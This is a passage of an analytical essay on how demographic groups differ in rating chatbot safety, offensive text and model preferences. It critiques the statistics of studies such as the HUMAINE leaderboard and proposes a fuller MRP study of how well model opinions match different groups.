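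Groups can differ greatly on particular prompts even when the average effect is weak. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical. But their regressions allowed the effect of ethnicity to vary between conversations only by phase or by how harmful experts considered the conversation.

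Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a similar pattern in ratings of online comments. They analysed one dataset on hate speech and another on offensiveness, using regressions with a separate effect for each rater and each comment. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data, which left out rater effects, had found some, possibly because it treated many ratings from one person as independent evidence about a group. But hateful words did raise older raters' offensiveness ratings more than younger raters'. The regressions used priors that push small effects strongly towards zero, and the offensiveness data came from only 262 people, so modest demographic effects may still exist.

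### Whether models agree less with some groups

These studies compared raters with one another. Two others compared raters with language models, by asking the models to label the same texts.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) combined five datasets on offensive language and hate speech, with 219,359 ratings in total. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each text and correlated the averages with labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models since replaced by newer ones. The only difference that appeared in all five datasets was that the models' labels correlated less well with Black people's ratings than with White people's. For GPT-4o mini, the gap in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Differences between men and women, and between other ethnic groups, appeared in some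 datasets but were absent or reversed in others.

Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap between Black and White raters. In one of the datasets, POPQUORN, about nine people rated each text, typically seven of them White and one or two Black. An average of seven ratings is much more reliable than a single rating. Suppose any two raters' answers correlate at 0.3, and Black and White people have identical opinions. A model whose labels correlate at 0.67 with the average of seven raters would then correlate at about 0.53 with the average of two and about 0.42 with one person's rating. GPT-4o mini's actual correlations on POPQUORN were 0.67 for White raters and 0.42 for Black raters, so noise could account for at least half the gap. The tests that Alipour and colleagues used to compare groups do not correct for this noise.

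The regression on individual ratings avoids this problem because it compares the model with one person at a time. The remaining difference is much smaller. A model that matched 60% of White raters' labels would match about 58% of Black raters' labels.

This regression, which included gender, ethnicity and the dataset, had a pseudo-*R*² (a measure of fit) of only 0.015, where 0 means the predictors do not help. The figure rose to 0.213 when the researchers added four other factors: how much raters disagreed about the text, how strict the rater was, how closely the rater agreed with others in the same group, and the rater's label. This comparison may understate the importance of demographics, because the researchers calculated all the added factors from the ratings, which also determine whether a rater and a model agree. The gap between Black and White raters also widened after the adjustment,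 with its coefficient going from −0.071 to −0.118.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use language models to label text. They tested three models with three prompts each on two toxicity tasks, one offensiveness task and one politeness task. The estimated probabilities of a model agreeing with particular groups were all between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the toxicity tasks. Disagreement among the human raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them.

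The study can't support that conclusion for small groups, because it merged everyone who was not White into one category. Alipour and colleagues used the same toxicity dataset on which the study found that models agreed less with White raters. They found that GPT-4o mini's labels correlated about equally with the ratings of Asian and White people (0.65 and 0.66), but less with those of Black people (0.41). The two studies used different measures and prompts, and noise affects the correlations, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But a merged category with many Asian raters could easily hide lower agreement with Black raters.

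It is also unsurprising that disagreement among raters strongly predicts how often a model agrees with them. If half the raters call a text toxic and half do not, any label the model gives will match only half of them. This limits the model's overall agreement with raters but does not show which people it tends to agree with.

### How HUMAINE ranks models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, the closest published use of MRP to evaluate language models. Researchers at Prolific had 23,404 people from the company's own panel compare 28 models. They recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in Britain and the United States, which gave 22 strata, such as British people aged 55 and over or American independents.

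Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The participant then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, including task performance and trust. The resulting preference rate is weak evidence of shared opinions, because nearly three quarters of the conversations were requests for information and 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in ties.

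The regression turns these choices into a skill for each model. For a comparison between models A and B, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

where *η* is A's advantage over B for this participant, and *ν* sets how common ties are. If *ν* is 0.22, two equally good models will tie 10% of the time and win 45% of the time each. An advantage of 0.2 raises A's chance of winning to 54% and lowers B's to 36%.

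The advantage depends on both models' general skill, *θ*, and on how much the participant's groups like each of them:

$$\eta=(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}(\Delta u_A-\Delta u_B),\qquad \Delta u=u^{\text{age}}+u^{\text{ethnicity}}+u^{\text{politics}}$$

Each *u* is an adjustment for one group, such as people aged 18 to 34. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one.

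The adjustments share a prior, as in MRP. The researchers draw each one from a normal distribution, centre the adjustments for each characteristic so that they average zero, and multiply them by a scale, *τ*. The prior for *τ* is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12. At that value, a typical adjustment changes a model's expected result against an equally good opponent by about 2 percentage points. The prior therefore favours small differences between groups, but the data can raise the estimate of *τ* if the groups disagree more.

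The last step adjusts the skills to the population:

$$\theta^{\text{pop}}=\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\sum_g w_g u_g^{\text{age}}+\sum_g w_g u_g^{\text{ethnicity}}+\sum_g w_g u_g^{\text{politics}}\right)$$

where *w* is each group's share of the population. From these skills, the researchers calculate how many points a model would earn by playing each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half for a tie. They repeat this in every posterior draw. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

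Participants' preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

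### Where HUMAINE departs from standard MRP

HUMAINE's regression has no interaction terms between age, ethnicity and politics, so its estimate for Black Republicans over 55 is the sum of three separate adjustments. The paper suggests that partial pooling absorbs some of the missing differences, but without a term for the combination, the regression can't estimate a preference specific to that group.

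The researchers tested whether this matters by measuring how often people in each combination of two characteristics declared a tie. Interactions accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, but these percentages include noise. The largest interaction in the US data was 2.0 percentage points, which is smaller than the 2.4-point standard error for a cell of 170 comparisons, the minimum in the US data, at a tie rate of about 11%. The largest British interaction was 8.5 points, but one British cell had only 26 observations, for a standard error of about 6 points. The test is also weak evidence about preferences, because two groups can declare equally many ties while favouring opposite models.

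HUMAINE also departs from standard MRP by weighting age, ethnicity and politics separately and averaging the adjustments on the scale of *η*. Standard MRP averages the predicted probabilities for joint cells. As when averaging over prompts, the two methods can give quite different answers if the values are far apart.

For HUMAINE this probably makes little difference, because its groups mostly agree. If a model has an advantage of 0.3 among half the population and 0.1 among the other half, the two methods differ by only about 0.1 points. The shortcut also needs no table of how many people have each combination of age, ethnicity and party. An evaluator studying divisive opinions could not rely on the shortcut, because the gaps between groups would be larger and the interactions would require that table.

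The political weights are harder to assess. The paper describes all its weights as census data, but neither country's census records party, and the paper cites no other source. An error in these weights would have little effect on the overall leaderboard. If a model's adjustments for Democrats and Republicans differ by 0.1, moving 10% of the population from one party to the other changes its score by about 0.07 points out of 27. The same error would matter far more for agreement on a political question. If the parties' match rates differed by 40 percentage points, moving that 10% would change the national estimate by 4 percentage points.

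Some people took part in HUMAINE several times, but its statistical model also has no participant-level effect, so its intervals may be too narrow. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that Prolific users and members of other panels differ in their attitudes to AI, and HUMAINE's weights cannot remove those differences.

Prolific had used a more conventional MRP in a pilot study with 514 Americans. Each person completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, with six models and rated the experience on 30 scales. Prolific used MRP to turn the ratings into national estimates and a bootstrap to calculate their uncertainty. But the pilot measured how people experienced the models, not whether the models shared their opinions.

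### How much of a rank shift is noise

Rankings exaggerate small differences when many models are nearly tied, as they were in the lower part of the HUMAINE leaderboard. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. By a rough calculation, a model appears about 157 times in a stratum with 2,200 comparisons of two models each, and the share of points it wins has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

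Suppose the 28 models' true shares are evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, with neighbouring models 1.5 points apart. Even if every group had the same preferences, a ranking based on one stratum's direct estimates would put the average model about two places from its true rank. If the shares ran from 20% to 80%, the average error would be about one and a half places. Noise of this size could account for all of the reported shifts for politics and ethnicity, and more than half of the shift for age.

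HUMAINE's regression should produce less noise than that, because it pools all the comparisons and shrinks the adjustments. If groups agreed, *τ* would be close to zero and each group's ranking would be close to the overall one. HUMAINE also had fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each age group had more data and its ranking should have been less noisy. Yet the shift for age was about twice as large as the shifts for ethnicity and politics. This makes a real age difference likely, although the comparison is not exact, because the regression shrinks differences less where they look larger and so lets more noise through.

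The paper reports the average shifts without intervals. It could have used its posterior draws to report the probability that a model's win share differs between two age groups by, say, 3 points or more. That would distinguish large disagreements from changes in rank among models that are almost equally popular.

In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused HUMAINE's votes to find mixtures of models that would do well even in the ethnic group that liked them least. They calculated each group's preferences from direct counts. The 28 models form 378 pairs, so a group with 2,200 comparisons has only about six votes per pair. The mixtures still improved results for the worst-served groups on votes they had set aside, which suggests that the counts contained some real differences between groups.

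Prolific has a commercial interest in HUMAINE because it sells access to the panel that HUMAINE used. The company also says in its *Product Updates* that it is applying its expertise to customers' AI training and evaluation. It has publicly released the votes, which lets outsiders check the rankings, but it has not released the conversations.

### Weak for individuals, visible in groups

In June 2026, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reported results from a larger version of HUMAINE with 51 models and 23,707 people. It states that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. It also reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain.

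Prolific reports the 1% figure only for how much people write in optional comments. Demographics were also almost unrelated to judgement style, such as whether people rated the model they chose as better on every quality or only on some. Neither result measures which model people prefer. Prolific's attempt to predict people's choices is more relevant. Its predictions were right about 66% of the time using only the conversation, and adding information about the rater barely improved them.

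Even so, demographics that are nearly useless for predicting one person's choice can still change a group's ranking of models. Suppose half the participants are American and half are British, and the win shares of 51 models are evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, or 0.8 percentage points apart. The table shows what happens to a model in the middle of the leaderboard.

| Win share in the US and Britain | Share of variation explained by country | Correct guesses from country alone | Difference in rank |
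|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | None |
| 51.5% and 48.5% | 0.09% | 51.5% | About 4 places |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% | About 12 places |

In the second row, country explains less than a thousandth of the variation in individual choices, yet the model ranks about four places higher in one country than in another. A characteristic that explains 1% of the variation can correspond to a gap of 10 points between two groups of equal size. Many evaluators would consider that a serious difference in how well a model serves the two groups.

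Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, give a general formula for this. If someone predicts the average judgement of *n* people, the expected squared error is

$$E\left[(\text{prediction}-\text{average})^2\right]=(\text{error in the expected judgement})^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where *σ*² is the variation between individuals that demographics cannot explain. In the last row of the table, someone who ignores country and predicts 50% for everyone is off by 5 points in each country. For one person, taking country into account reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.2475, or by 1%. For the average of 100 people from the same country, it reduces the error from about 0.005 to 0.0025, or by half. Country is no more informative in the second case, but the individual differences that obscured its effect have mostly averaged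 out.

The researchers' data on offensive language fit this explanation. Across three datasets, no single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. When the researchers described each rater's background to nine language models and had them reason about it, accuracy for individuals stayed at about 59%, but the mean squared error for groups fell from 0.263 to 0.235.

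Part of that improvement may be unrelated to groups. The error for the whole pool of raters fell even more, from 0.191 to 0.128, although most group differences cancel out in the whole pool. One likely reason is that a model with no information about the raters tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for all of them. Any description that makes its answers vary will bring their average closer to that of a divided public.

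Any one model's rank could differ by three or four places between countries by chance. Prolific's 50,769 decisive votes amount to about 2,000 per model. If half came from each country, the difference between a model's two win shares would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and the gap in the second row of the table is 3 points. A shift in the same direction across several related models is stronger evidence of a real difference than a shift in one model.

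### What weak demographics mean for MRP

In Buttice and Highton's tests on political opinion, how well demographics predicted individual answers had little effect on MRP's accuracy. Good group-level predictors and large differences between groups mattered much more. Weak prediction of individuals is therefore not in itself a reason to reject MRP. A bigger concern for AI evaluators is that the groups may differ by only a few points.

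Shrinkage is very strong when groups' true rates are close to their predictions. If the two typically differ by 1.5 percentage points, a group needs about 1,100 raters, with one judgement each, before its own data get as much weight as the prediction (0.25 / 0.015²). With 20 raters, its data get less than 2% of the weight. Such estimates would be close to the truth but of little use for ranking the groups, as in Buttice and Highton's simulations.

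Poststratification will also change little. If two groups differ by 3 points and the sample is split 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, weighting moves the overall estimate by only 0.9 points. The make-up of the panel can still matter, because age and party may be poor predictors of what people think even when other differences between people are large. If the people who join the panel differ in their opinions from others in the same demographic cell, the estimate could have a large bias, and demographic weights would remove almost none of it.

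Prolific is looking for characteristics that predict ratings better. In its data, judgement style was partly stable: people who had judged in a certain way once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again. Models' win shares also differed by 25 to 40 points between styles. However, Prolific works out a person's style from the ratings themselves, so style can't be used to predict them. Poststratification would also require knowing how many people in the population have each style, and nobody knows this. Prolific is now surveying participants about their psychology and their attitudes to AI, but MRP would need population counts for those traits too.

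Averages over all conversations may also understate how much demographics matter. HUMAINE does not model interactions between groups and topics, so it would mostly miss disagreements between groups that arise only on subjects such as policing or religion.

### What a full MRP study of opinions would add

No published study appears to have used full MRP to estimate how closely a language model's opinions match those of different groups. Studies of this question have mostly used direct estimates. Williams and colleagues, for instance, pooled the subgroups available for each characteristic and treated the result as an approximation of the full World Values Survey. HUMAINE models small groups and adjusts its estimates to the population, but it measures which language model people prefer.

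The missing study is feasible. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* applied MRP to a November 2024 survey of 1,370 American adults to estimate how people use language models. It adjusted for political affiliation as well as age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and place of residence. A similar regression could estimate how people would answer the questions put to a model. Such a survey could also estimate how many chatbot users fall in each poststratification cell, which no census records.

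A full study would model people's own answers, with effects for raters and questions and the interactions that HUMAINE leaves out. Its most useful part would be a test on small groups whose views the researchers had measured well. They could recruit about 150 randomly selected people from each of several small groups, give the regression the answers of only 20 people per group, and compare its estimates with the answers of the other 130. On an evenly divided question, the direct estimate from those 130 people would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a 10-point error in most cases. Averaging over many questions would make the test more precise. Recruiting the same groups from an opt-in panel as well would show how much of the error came from the panel rather than the regression.
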